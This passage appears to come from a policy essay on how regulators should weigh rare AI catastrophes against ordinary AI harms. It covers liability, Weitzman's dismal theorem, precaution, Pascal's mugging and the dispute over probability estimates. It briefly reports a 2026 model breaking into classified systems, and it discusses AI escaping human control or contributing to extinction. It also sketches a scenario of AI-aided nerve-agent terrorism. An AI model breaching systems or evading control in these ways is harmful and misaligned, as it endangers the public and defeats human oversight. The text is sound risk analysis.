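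Sometimes the first serious error is fatal. In August 2012 a software error at Knight Capital, then the largest high-frequency trader of American shares, sent unintended orders to the market for about 45 minutes, which Wentworth says destroyed the company. He was then an intern at another trading firm, where everybody already knew that one bug could ruin them, and Knight's failure was a useful reminder. An industry can therefore learn from an error that destroys one company, but not from one that destroys the whole industry or the society around it.

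### Risks nobody has lived through

Governments also learn from disasters and often pass safety laws after them. Duke legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argued in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016) that governments neglect catastrophes too rare for anyone to have experienced.

Wiener gives three reasons for the neglect of rare, extreme risks. People judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can think of an example, and for the rarest disasters there is none. They also feel less concern for each victim as the number grows, which psychologists call mass numbing. Finally, the threat of punishment is weak if the disaster might destroy the company responsible or even the courts. This is an extreme case of the judgment-proof problem, and Weil notes that nobody would be left to sue over human extinction.

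The first two reasons explain why voters might not make up for what the courts fail to do. But people can also exaggerate a danger they have never experienced if it is vivid enough, as many do with accidents at nuclear power plants. They may do the same with AI disasters, which films have depicted vividly for decades.

Governments can also respond to a demonstrated danger without first experiencing the harm. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found unknown security holes in every major operating system and web browser. According to Trout and colleagues, the head of the US National Security Agency told senators that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. They also report that the US government later blocked or delayed wider releases of such models, before any catastrophe had happened, partly because it doubted their safeguards. Wiener's account fits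 this case less well than it fits dangers that nobody can demonstrate in advance.

### Ordinary harm that nobody pays for

Courts, insurers and engineers therefore often fail to deal with extreme harm. But if regulators concentrate on extreme harm, they must rely on these groups to deal with ordinary harm, which the groups often fail to do for AI.

In Shavell's model, a firm can escape liability because it can't pay or because nobody sues. He thinks the second is especially likely when harm is widely scattered or hard to trace. The bank's wrongly refused loans do $20 million of harm a year. If one victim in a hundred sues and recovers the $1,000 that the refusal cost them, the bank pays $200,000, or 1% of the harm. The firm that might cause $1 trillion of damage faces a threat worth 2% of that damage, so by this measure the bank has even less reason to be careful.

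The share of victims who sue may be even lower than one in a hundred. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive, so few people would sue over $1,000. In his example, a precaution costs a hundredth of the harm it would certainly prevent, but if suing costs more than the harm, no victim will sue and the firm has no reason to take the precaution. A refused borrower may also not know that a model made the decision, let alone that the decision was wrong, because only the bank can compare thousands of applications. Proving the error would take an expert witness and access to the model.

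Markets help in some cases. The bank loses interest when it turns away people who would have repaid, so it has some reason to improve the model. Borrowers can also try other banks, unless those use the same model. Customers who understand a product's dangers will pay less for it, but many of the people AI systems harm are not customers. Some harms have no obvious person to compensate. Weil's examples are election interference and misinformation, though he doubts that either is a very large risk.

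The two failures differ mainly in how easily lawmakers could fix them. For firms that usually escape liability, Shavell proposes multiplying the damages, so that if one victim in a hundred wins, the court awards each winner a hundred times the loss. Each winning borrower would get $100,000, and a bank could afford the $20 million total. Courts could also let borrowers sue as a group, and lawmakers could make banks publish their error rates. But multiplying the damages would not work for a firm that already stands to lose everything it owns.

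There is a real case for giving regulators the job of preventing catastrophes, because nobody else is likely to do it. But the borrowers can manage without a regulator only if lawmakers have made these repairs. Until then, a specialist with the power to inspect the bank's records may be the only person who can discover that the model is wrong.

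## How much weight to give a small chance of disaster

Even after the agency has worked out which harms the courts and insurers will leave to it, it must decide how much an unlikely disaster should count. The opening example used expected harm, which treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $40 billion as equal to a certain loss of $40 million. Some economists think this rule fails for the very worst disasters, and some lawyers and risk researchers would replace it with a rule based mainly on the worst case.

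### The dismal theorem

Measuring expected harm in dollars gives every dollar the same weight, even though a dollar matters more to people who have lost nearly everything. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth 1/C^η to a person, where C is their consumption (what they have to live on) and η measures how strongly they dislike risk. If η is 2, someone who has lost 90% of their consumption values an extra dollar 100 times as much as before.

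This adjustment hardly affects the attack on air traffic control. In a country that consumes $20 trillion a year, a loss of $40 billion is 0.2% of consumption, which makes a dollar only about 0.4% more valuable. The adjustment matters when a disaster could take most of what a whole society has. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that the expected loss from such disasters can be infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

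The argument begins with the limits of what we can learn from data. Let Y be the natural logarithm of the ratio of future consumption to today's, so that Y is 0 if consumption doesn't change and −2.3 if it falls by 90%. Suppose Y follows a bell curve with a known average but an unknown spread. An analyst has to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and the true spread may be much larger than the estimate. Averaging over all the possible spreads gives a Student-t distribution, whose tail follows a power law. More observations make the tail thinner, but it still follows a power law for any finite number of them. Similarly, uncertainty about the flaw in the banks' shared model turned thin-tailed losses into fat-tailed ones.

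The next step is to multiply the probability of each outcome by the value of a dollar in that outcome. As Y falls, the probability shrinks as a power law, but the value of a dollar grows exponentially. Suppose η is 2 and the probability falls with the tenth power of Y. Going from Y = −10 to Y = −20 then makes the outcome about 1,000 times less likely, but makes a dollar 485 million times more valuable. Each further doubling widens this gap, so the total grows without limit. Taken literally, this means society should give up almost everything it has now to guarantee a little more consumption in the worst possible future.

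Weitzman did not take it literally. He put a floor under consumption, below which society dies, and set the floor according to how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. Call this value V and measure it in years of consumption. Studies of how people trade money against danger put the value of one person's life at very roughly 100 years of average consumption, and Weitzman thought the figure for a whole civilisation should be much higher. With a floor the expected loss is finite, but it still depends heavily on V. If η is 2, his assumptions imply that society should pay up to

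Vp / (1 + Vp)

of its consumption to remove a probability p of a disaster that ends everything. With V at 1,000 and p at 1 in 200, that is 83% of consumption, a figure Weitzman gives himself. With V at 100, it is 33%. Nobody knows which value of V is right, so an agency could defend almost any budget this way.

Weitzman admitted that he did not know how to turn the theorem into policy, and worried that it might freeze all progress if taken too literally. He was more confident that analysts should not treat a probability as zero just because it is small and imprecise. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to these basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. The 2009 paper includes AI, as "runaway computer systems", among about half a dozen nightmare scenarios that might compare with climate change. Weitzman thought climate change was the most worrying of them, but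 conceded that this might be little more than raw intuition.

### Replies to the theorem

William Nordhaus, an economist known for his climate models, objected to Weitzman's assumption that a dollar becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. In a discussion draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) imagines an asteroid that might destroy the Earth and would cost $10 trillion to deflect. Under Weitzman's assumption, without a floor on consumption, society should pay the $10 trillion even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^20 or far smaller. Nordhaus thinks real societies accept tiny chances of total destruction when prevention is ruinously expensive.

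Nordhaus also showed that a fat tail alone does not make the average value of a dollar infinite. If falls in consumption follow a power law, the average is finite as long as the tail exponent α is greater than η. To see how fat the tail is in practice, he measured ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls of more than about 15%, α was 4.2. For falls of more than 70%, it was about 2.4, with a wide margin of error.

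Nordhaus concluded that this tail was too thin for the theorem to apply, because with an exponent of 3 the average would become infinite only if η were at least 4. He seems to have mixed up two exponents. His condition uses the exponent of the probability density, which is one lower than the exponent he estimated, so η would only have to reach 3, or about 2.4 for the worst collapses. Economists commonly use values between 1.5 and 4, so his data are less reassuring than he thought. They also describe single countries, which could still trade with their neighbours or ask them for help.

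Another of Nordhaus's objections is harder to answer. The theorem describes how bad the future might be but includes no policies. If nobody could deflect the largest asteroids, they should not affect the budget, however dreadful they are. A regulator likewise needs to know how much of the tail it can remove, which is the fourth premise of the argument for putting extreme events first. In the published version of his article, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis should apply.

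Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, agreed with Nordhaus that the value of a dollar must have an upper limit. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010), he compared two distributions of future warming, a fat-tailed power law and a thin-tailed exponential. Both give about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C. In his deliberately simple model, 6°C of warming destroys 86% of consumption and 15°C destroys 94%. Without a limit, the average value of a dollar (with η at 2) is 13 under the exponential distribution and infinite under the power law. If the value of a dollar stops rising at 6°C, the average is about 11 under the exponential and 9 under the power law, so the exponential justifies more spending. If it stops rising at 15°C, the averages are about 13 and 17, so the power law justifies more.

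The shape of the tail therefore doesn't determine how much to spend. Pindyck thinks a large budget requires only a bad enough disaster, a non-negligible probability, and some way to reduce the danger. Weitzman's own figure of 83% supports this view because it comes from an example with no fat tail, in which the only outcomes are survival and a 1 in 200 chance of destruction.

This helps the weak version of the argument about AI, since nobody would have to establish the tail exponent of AI harms before spending money to guard against a plausible catastrophe. It helps the strong version less, because putting extreme events ahead of everything else still requires showing that they account for most of the harm regulators could prevent. Tails can also matter a great deal without being the only thing that matters. *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) reports that fat-tailed inputs strongly affected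 a climate model's results, but that the weight given to the future could still matter as well.

### Precaution against ruin

The precautionary principle is a way to act without calculating an expected loss. Under each of its versions, a lack of proof of harm is no reason to delay protection. The version in the 1992 Rio Declaration applies to threats of serious or irreversible damage to the environment, and it calls only for cost-effective measures, so anyone who applies it still has to compare costs with benefits.

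Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, extend the principle to human extinction caused by AI. They argue that it is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges governments to regulate. They say most experts who warn of extinction do not consider it likely, but think the risk is too unclear to dismiss. Governments would still decide how much to do under such a duty, and an agency could satisfy it with either two specialists or ten.

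Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) propose a stricter version in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They reserve the principle for ruin, meaning irreversible damage that spreads through a whole system, such as the extinction of humanity. If people suspect that an activity could cause ruin, its supporters would have to show with near certainty that it is safe. They consider ordinary risk management enough for everything else. For example, they would allow small amounts of nuclear power because an accident does local damage that scientists understand fairly well. They would severely limit genetically modified crops because these can spread and crossbreed beyond anybody's control.

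Very few AI harms would meet this test. The refused loans are local, and even an attack that killed 4,000 air passengers would not threaten the survival of society. An AI-designed pathogen that spread around the world might qualify. The principle is a poor basis for giving priority to rare, extreme events in general, since most of them fall well short of ruin.

One of Taleb and colleagues' two main arguments for treating ruin differently is that small risks add up when people keep taking them. With a 1% chance of ruin each year, the chance of surviving 100 years is 0.99^100, or 37%, and for 500 years it is below 1%. If one year's risk seems acceptable on its own, the same reasoning would justify taking it again the next year.

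That arithmetic assumes the danger never falls. If the yearly chance started at 1% and halved every decade, society would have an 82% chance of surviving the century, and most of the danger would be over by then. The argument is strong against a permanent habit of taking risks, but weaker against a temporary period of danger, which is how some people see the development of advanced AI.

The other argument is that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny probability of it. But this argument makes all chances of ruin equally bad. An agency could not use it to choose between a policy with a 1 in 10 chance of ruin and one with a 1 in 10 million chance, because both have an infinite expected loss.

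Taleb and colleagues avoid part of this problem by treating some risks as practically zero, noting that life on Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. Weitzman also drew on evolution but reached the opposite conclusion about the same crops. He thought an engineered plant was unlikely to take over in the wild because nature had already tried endless combinations of genes. Taleb and colleagues reply that genetic engineering skips the slow, local testing that makes natural changes safe. So people who agree on the principle can still disagree about what could cause ruin, and AI has no comparable history to consult.

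Their practical advice is easier to accept. They prefer to remove sources of danger or build barriers that stop harm from spreading, rather than add complicated new protections that may fail in unexpected ways. Limiting how many airports can depend on one AI system would fit this advice.

### Maximin and the dangers of caution

Cass Sunstein, whose work Kolt used, is the best-known critic of the precautionary principle. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, he argues that every option carries risks, so a regulator that tried to guard against all of them could neither act nor do nothing. For example, banning an AI system from hospitals would protect patients from its mistakes but expose them to other mistakes that it would have caught.

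Taleb and colleagues answer that Sunstein fails to separate local harm from global ruin. A person who crosses a road at the wrong moment does not cause everyone else to do the same. This reply is good when only one option could lead to ruin, but it does not help if AI might enable an engineered pandemic and might also help scientists stop a natural one. Taleb and colleagues dismiss a similar argument, that genetically modified crops might prevent famine, by comparing it to playing Russian roulette to get out of poverty. The comparison is fair only if there is a safer way to prevent famine.

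Sunstein accepts some forms of precaution. He has proposed a principle for catastrophic harm, under which regulators should take very unlikely catastrophes seriously, count indirect effects such as panic, and pay extra for safety, much as people pay for insurance. They should also consider what the precaution costs and whether it could itself cause a catastrophe. For instance, a government that halted AI research might let a less careful rival take the lead.

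If regulators cannot estimate the probabilities, they might turn to maximin, Kolt's alternative to the precautionary principle. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* names AI as a possible case of such uncertainty. Maximin's weakness is that it considers only the worst outcome. Suppose a safety rule costs $10 billion a year if there is no attack. An attack would cost $40 billion without the rule and $39 billion with it, including the cost of the rule. Regulators using maximin would adopt the rule, although it lowers the expected loss only if the yearly chance of an attack is above 91%.

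Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) calls maximin, the rule of choosing the policy with the least bad worst case, a "terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to make people worse off. He finds it attractive under four conditions, including that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. But he notes that ordinary cost-benefit analysis might then recommend eliminating those worst cases even without maximin. The rule makes more of a difference under Knightian uncertainty, when probabilities are unknown, but even then it gives a clear answer only if one policy's worst case is less terrible than the other's. If both developing AI and halting it could conceivably end in extinction, maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

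### Pascal's mugging

Rules that let a large enough harm outweigh even the smallest probability are open to an objection called Pascal's mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, came up with the name, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the idea into a short dialogue in 2009. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. Pascal does not believe him, but can't be certain that he is lying. The mugger keeps increasing the reward until even a minuscule chance of receiving it is worth more than the wallet. If Pascal maximises expected value, he has to hand over the wallet.

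The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) that the obvious solutions, ignoring tiny probabilities or limiting how much any outcome can count, have unwelcome consequences. Imagine that you hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. Somebody offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you a 99.9% chance of ten years. Each further ticket multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

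Each swap looks like a good deal because you accept a slightly higher risk in return for ten times as much life. After 50,000 swaps, however, you have given up a guaranteed year of life for a chance of about 1 in 5 × 10^21 of an enormously longer one, and you will almost certainly die at once. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory has one of three unattractive results. Under a reckless theory, you should make all the swaps. Under a timid theory, you should refuse at some point, however much larger the next prize is and however little extra risk it carries. The remaining option is to deny that a series of improvements must leave you better off.

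The same choice applies to rules for regulators. Treating ruin as an infinite harm is reckless, because any chance of preventing it would justify any finite sacrifice. A limit like Pindyck's leads towards timidity, because beyond some point a much larger disaster counts for hardly any more than a smaller one. Both results are uncomfortable, so the paradox is no reason to prefer one rule to the other.

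It also matters only for probabilities far below those in most of the debate about AI. The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed put the chance of catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities at 21.5% by 2030. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, more than a third saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. These figures may be much too high. But even the lowest forecast mentioned earlier, for a far larger disaster, was 0.01% by 2030. That is 1 in 10,000, and people routinely insure their homes against risks of that size. Anyone who wants to dismiss AI catastrophe as a Pascal's mugging would first need to show that the probability is minuscule.

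The objection is stronger against a single measure, which may have only a tiny chance of making a difference even if the disaster itself is fairly likely. Suppose one extra specialist would reduce the yearly chance of the attack on air traffic control from 1 in 1,000 to 0.999 in 1,000, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it each year. If the attack would do $40 billion of harm, as assumed earlier, that reduction is worth $40,000 a year, probably less than the specialist's salary. Ordinary arithmetic gives a sensible answer here because the harm is finite. But if somebody replaces the $40 billion with the value of all future generations, a one-in-a-million chance would justify almost any expense.

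### Weighing disaster against the benefits of AI

A regulator that considers only harm has no reason to allow a dangerous technology. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers the benefits as well. In his simplest example, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how long to use AI before switching it off, which ends both the growth and the danger.

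Jones's solution is to stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, where ten is the growth rate divided by the risk. He assumes that a year of life is initially worth six years of consumption. This value rises as people get richer, because extra consumption benefits them less while they still have their lives to lose. How quickly it rises depends on η.

| η | Years of using AI | Total chance of extinction | Final consumption compared with the start |
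|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% | 55 times |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 1.6 times |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 1.3 times |

A small change in η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, turns a society that would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction into one that would accept hardly any risk. Economists disagree about η by more than this, so a government cannot use the model to decide when to stop. The model does show why high growth alone is a weak argument for accepting a danger to everybody. If extra consumption soon loses its value, even enormous wealth does little to make up for a few percentage points of risk.

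The result changes if AI also helps people live longer. Jones finds that people would then accept a much larger chance of extinction, even with η at 2 or 3, because both the benefit and the risk would be counted in lives. Whether AI will cure diseases may therefore matter more to this calculation than how rich it makes people.

Governments can also pay for safety instead of stopping AI development. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies use as the value of preventing one death. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of dying is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US output per person. He also notes that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the COVID-19 pandemic to deal with a risk of death of around 0.3%. His model supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk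 from AI under a wide range of assumptions, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

That would be around $300 billion a year in the United States, so the assumption about how much the spending would reduce the risk is crucial. If safety research and regulation cannot reduce the risk, the right amount to spend on them is zero, however large the risk. Nobody has good evidence about how much risk the first $10 billion would remove, let alone the last $10 billion.

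Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman consider a third option, to adopt the technology slowly while learning how dangerous it is. Their *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models a new technology that raises productivity in many industries but might turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some of the industries already using it cannot go back to the old technology. The best policy in the model is therefore to start with little use and speed up adoption as disaster seems less likely.

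If the damage would be proportional to the productivity gains, a technology that improves faster should, surprisingly, spread more slowly, because more would be lost if its dangers were discovered too late. Companies will adopt it too fast if they do not pay for all the damage. A single rule for every industry helps but generally doesn't fully fix this, since the danger differs between industries. A regulator might instead let banks experiment with AI while requiring air traffic control to wait.

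Delaying a technology is useful only if people learn something in the meantime, and they learn very little about rare disasters from a few years without one. Slower adoption therefore makes most sense if researchers use the time to test systems and investigate near misses. Some dangers may appear only after a technology is in wide use, and people would not learn about those by waiting.

### Several disasters at once

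AI is one of several things that could cause a catastrophe, and money spent on reducing its risks is not available for preventing pandemics or nuclear war. Pindyck imagines 12 possible catastrophes, each of which society would pay 10% of GDP to avoid if it were the only one. Avoiding all of them would then cost 120% of GDP, which is impossible. Studying each danger separately can therefore produce recommendations that look sensible individually but can't all be carried out.

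In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck worked out how to choose which catastrophes to prevent. The threat of other catastrophes makes the future poorer on average, which gives society more reason to avoid a further loss. But paying to prevent the others leaves less money for everything else, which lowers the value of preventing any one of them. When there are many threats, the second effect is usually larger.

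Suppose that η is 2 and that preventing each of the 12 catastrophes would cost 7% of consumption for ever. Since society would pay 10% to be rid of any one of them, each looks like a bargain. Under Martin and Pindyck's rule, removing m of them is as good as multiplying consumption by

(1 + m/9) × 0.93^m

The first factor is the benefit. Removing one danger is as good as multiplying consumption by 1/0.9, a gain of one ninth, and each further danger removed adds another ninth. The second factor is the share of consumption left after paying for prevention. Multiplying the two factors gives 1.03 for removing one danger, equivalent to 3% more consumption. Removing five gives the maximum, 1.08. Removing all 12 gives 0.98, which leaves society worse off than removing none.

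The 12 catastrophes in this example are identical, so it doesn't matter which five society prevents. Real dangers differ in cost and severity, so the best choice depends on the whole list. An agency that deals only with AI can estimate what its own precautions would achieve, but it cannot tell from that alone whether they should be among the ones society pays for. Someone with authority over the whole budget has to compare AI with the other dangers and with the everyday problems the same money could solve.

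## Acting on risks whose probabilities nobody can measure

The choice between the refused loans and the attack on air traffic control depends on how likely the attack is. On the earlier figures, the attack does more expected harm than the loans if its yearly chance is above 1 in 2,000, and less if it is below that. Critics say nobody knows whether the chance is above or below that threshold, or how to find out.

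Sunstein and Kolt discuss Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can measure the probabilities of the possible outcomes. It is named after the economist Frank Knight, who described it in 1921. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Dark Speculation* (2025) that AI also presents a harder problem, radical uncertainty, in which people cannot even list everything that might go wrong.

### Three ways to justify a probability

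Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the most thorough case against relying on probability estimates of existential risk from AI. Their paper, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, considers three ways a forecaster might persuade a sceptic: past events, theory and personal judgment.

Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, who are called a reference class. Their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they choose. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

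A good theory can help researchers estimate a risk when they have no past events to count, as it does for large asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor say this works only because asteroids are a purely physical system, whereas the danger from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI.

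Henderson and colleagues used much the same method for cyber events, extrapolating from many small ones to a few huge ones. Their estimate of how often the largest losses would happen was extremely uncertain, which partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But their work also shows that the objection is weaker for the attack on air traffic control than for extinction, because an agency can at least start with data on past cyberattacks, while there is no comparable record for human extinction.

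Because nobody can measure these probabilities, estimates rest on personal judgment, and forecasters' judgments differ enormously. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few people changed their minds. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median estimate was 3% for the AI experts and 0.38% for the forecasters.

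Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' track records cannot show who exaggerates the risk of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. The two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score. They conclude that such exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

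Comparing forecasters' skill at predicting rare events is hard mostly because they are given different events, so luck hides the small difference in skill. If they forecast the same events, about 100,000 forecasts are enough to tell them apart, or about 1,000 if every event really has a chance below 1%. A simpler check is to find 300 unrelated events that one forecaster gave a 1% chance each. If those figures were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none happened. But nobody has 300 comparable possible AI catastrophes to check, and skill at forecasting floods or coups may not carry over to AI.

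*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, defends probabilities because they show who has predicted AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor also want forecasts of AI progress, but they don't think accurate ones are evidence of skill at forecasting extinction.

Markets could be another source of probability estimates. The economist Tyler Cowen wants people who expect a catastrophe to make trades that would profit from growing alarm. Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* (2026) reports that fear of hacking has helped raise cybersecurity share prices, but that bets on the worst dangers are hard to place; nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

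Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that there are also reasons the estimates could be too low, but don't discuss them because they think the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to restrict freedom. That political principle has no bearing on how high the true risk is.

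### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor favour responding to the danger with policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Adding the second radar system suggested earlier for air traffic control would be one such policy. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions would increase it, and governments should also want policies that help if the risk is high. Their test does seem lopsided, since it excludes anything that is useful only in a disaster, such as a ship's lifeboats.

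In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish uncertainty that research can resolve from uncertainty that it can't. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. No measurement could settle whether there will be a nuclear war in the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor think the danger of AI escaping human control is more like the asteroid, because research might show that the true risk is zero. They expect a system that took orders too literally to fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

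The attack on air traffic control is more like the nuclear war, because its likelihood depends on whether somebody decides to try it. Research on AI systems cannot settle that question.

Their main recommendation is resilience, which means acting in advance so that society can limit the damage when something goes wrong. They suggest four kinds of measures:

- protecting institutions that AI might weaken, such as the free press;
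- building expertise, for example by funding research, hiring technical staff in government and requiring developers to be more open;
- setting up early warning systems, defences against known dangers, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers;
- spreading power more widely, by encouraging competition, openly released models and several regulators instead of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect all but the last kind of measure to help however AI develops. They concede that the last kind, which spreads power, could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

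Kolt could have written much of this list. The disagreement is over restrictions, such as licences for building powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor returned to these restrictions in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* in May 2026. Stephen Downes, a blogger who disagrees with them, quotes them as saying that extraordinary interventions tend to respond to anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, restrict people who are not directly responsible for it, and bypass the normal processes of government.

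Taleb's imaginary law on cockpit doors has two of these features, since it takes effect before the attack and makes airlines pay to stop hijackers. Yet a legislature could pass it like any other safety rule, so these two features alone are a poor reason to reject a policy.

### Do the precedents fit?

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, replied to the 2024 essay in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Lawfare, 2024). Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson says this principle would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. He notes that governments have long acted on risks they could not calculate precisely, such as climate change, pandemics and genetic modification.

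Climate change and pandemics are imperfect precedents for AI. Climate scientists have temperature records and physical models, and Cirillo and Taleb could study 72 epidemics. Tokson concedes that the uncertainty about AI is greater.

Genetic modification is a closer match, since governments acted on suspected harms that nobody had seen. European countries kept most genetically modified crops out of their fields, while American farmers planted them widely. The precedent shows that regulating under uncertainty is normal, but it doesn't show which side regulated well.

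Tokson also thinks people can estimate the risk of extinction by multiplying three probabilities: that someone builds an AI more capable than humans, that its goals conflict with ours, and that it then wipes us out. Each of these events has partial precedents. Computers already beat people at chess, some AI systems have pursued the wrong goal, and humans have driven many less capable species extinct.

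Multiplying the three probabilities also multiplies their uncertainty. If each could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, the product could range from 0.0125% to 12.5%, a thousandfold difference. That is even wider than the gap between the upper and lower quartiles of the AI experts' estimates in the tournament. Breaking up the problem shows where people disagree, but it doesn't produce a number precise enough for a cost-benefit calculation.

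Tokson also overstates the agreement among experts. He says a majority give at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent. He appears to mean the 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a chance that high, depending on how the question was worded.

His basic point still holds despite these problems, because an agency can often act without an exact probability. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million a year and would halve the chance of the attack on air traffic control. It is worth the money if the yearly chance of the attack is otherwise above 1 in 2,000. If every reasonable estimate were above that, the agency could adopt the precaution without deciding which estimate was right. If some were higher and others lower, it would have to look for better evidence or a cheaper precaution.

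### Waiting for evidence

In 2024 California considered a bill to impose safety requirements on developers of advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor report that many scholars who opposed it thought the government was exceeding its authority on the basis of unconvincing arguments. Some critics of such laws call for "evidence-based" policy, under which regulators would wait for evidence of marginal risk, the risk a system adds beyond what existing technology makes possible.

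Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding too much proof before regulating can delay the gathering of evidence. AI companies know the most about their own systems, and regulators who need evidence before they can make companies share that knowledge may never get it. Casper and his co-authors compare this with tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when calls for more evidence helped those industries delay regulation. They think the first AI rules should help governments find and study the risks.

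Tobacco and fossil fuels are persuasive partly because we now know that both do great harm. Someone choosing examples before the harm was known would also have picked some dangers that turned out to be imaginary. But the point about who holds the evidence doesn't depend on these examples, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept it. They want "evidence-seeking policies" too, and complain that we know strikingly little about how criminals and other attackers use AI. The two sides disagree mainly about what governments should restrict while they wait for evidence.

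CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on one used in aviation, to supply missing data on the frequency and size of losses. Reporting rules would soon fill such a database with plenty of small failures and some near misses, but it could take decades to record enough catastrophes to measure their frequency. *Radical Optionality* gives another reason to begin early, which is that governments would need years to build the institutions for overseeing very powerful AI.

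Some forecasts are useful without a probability. In October 2026 Casper discussed a "pre-mortem" of a major terrorist attack using AI in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has happened and work out how it came about. The researchers expect the attackers to use either an open-weight model, which anyone can download, or a closed model with poor safeguards. An agency could use this forecast to decide which models to examine without knowing how likely an attack was.

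### Dark speculation

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his co-authors want to make this kind of exercise routine. They worry that analysts who learn only from past disasters will assume nothing worse can happen. They propose "dark speculation", which combines imaginary disasters with the skills of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers.

They based the idea on the US Treasury's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which sends insurers a description of an imaginary attack each year in an exercise called a data call. In one scenario, a car bomb containing radioactive caesium-137 explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and the wind spreads the contamination about 10 kilometres to the northeast. Insurers must estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical expenses. Because the scenario specifies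 the exact location and wind direction, each insurer can work out which of its customers would be affected.

For AI, Carpenter and colleagues propose six steps:

1. An agency writes a detailed story in which AI contributes to a catastrophe.
2. Underwriters estimate how likely the catastrophe is and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters follow real events and update their estimates for those.
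4. The agency combines all the estimates into one figure for the risk.
5. It publishes the story and the new figure.
6. It writes another story and repeats the process.

In one scenario, a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent and contaminates New York subway cars carrying 5,000 people. Such a scenario can be useful even if nobody knows how likely it is, because it shows where somebody could have prevented the deaths. For instance, a suspicious request to the model might have led the authorities to check laboratories or warn passengers.

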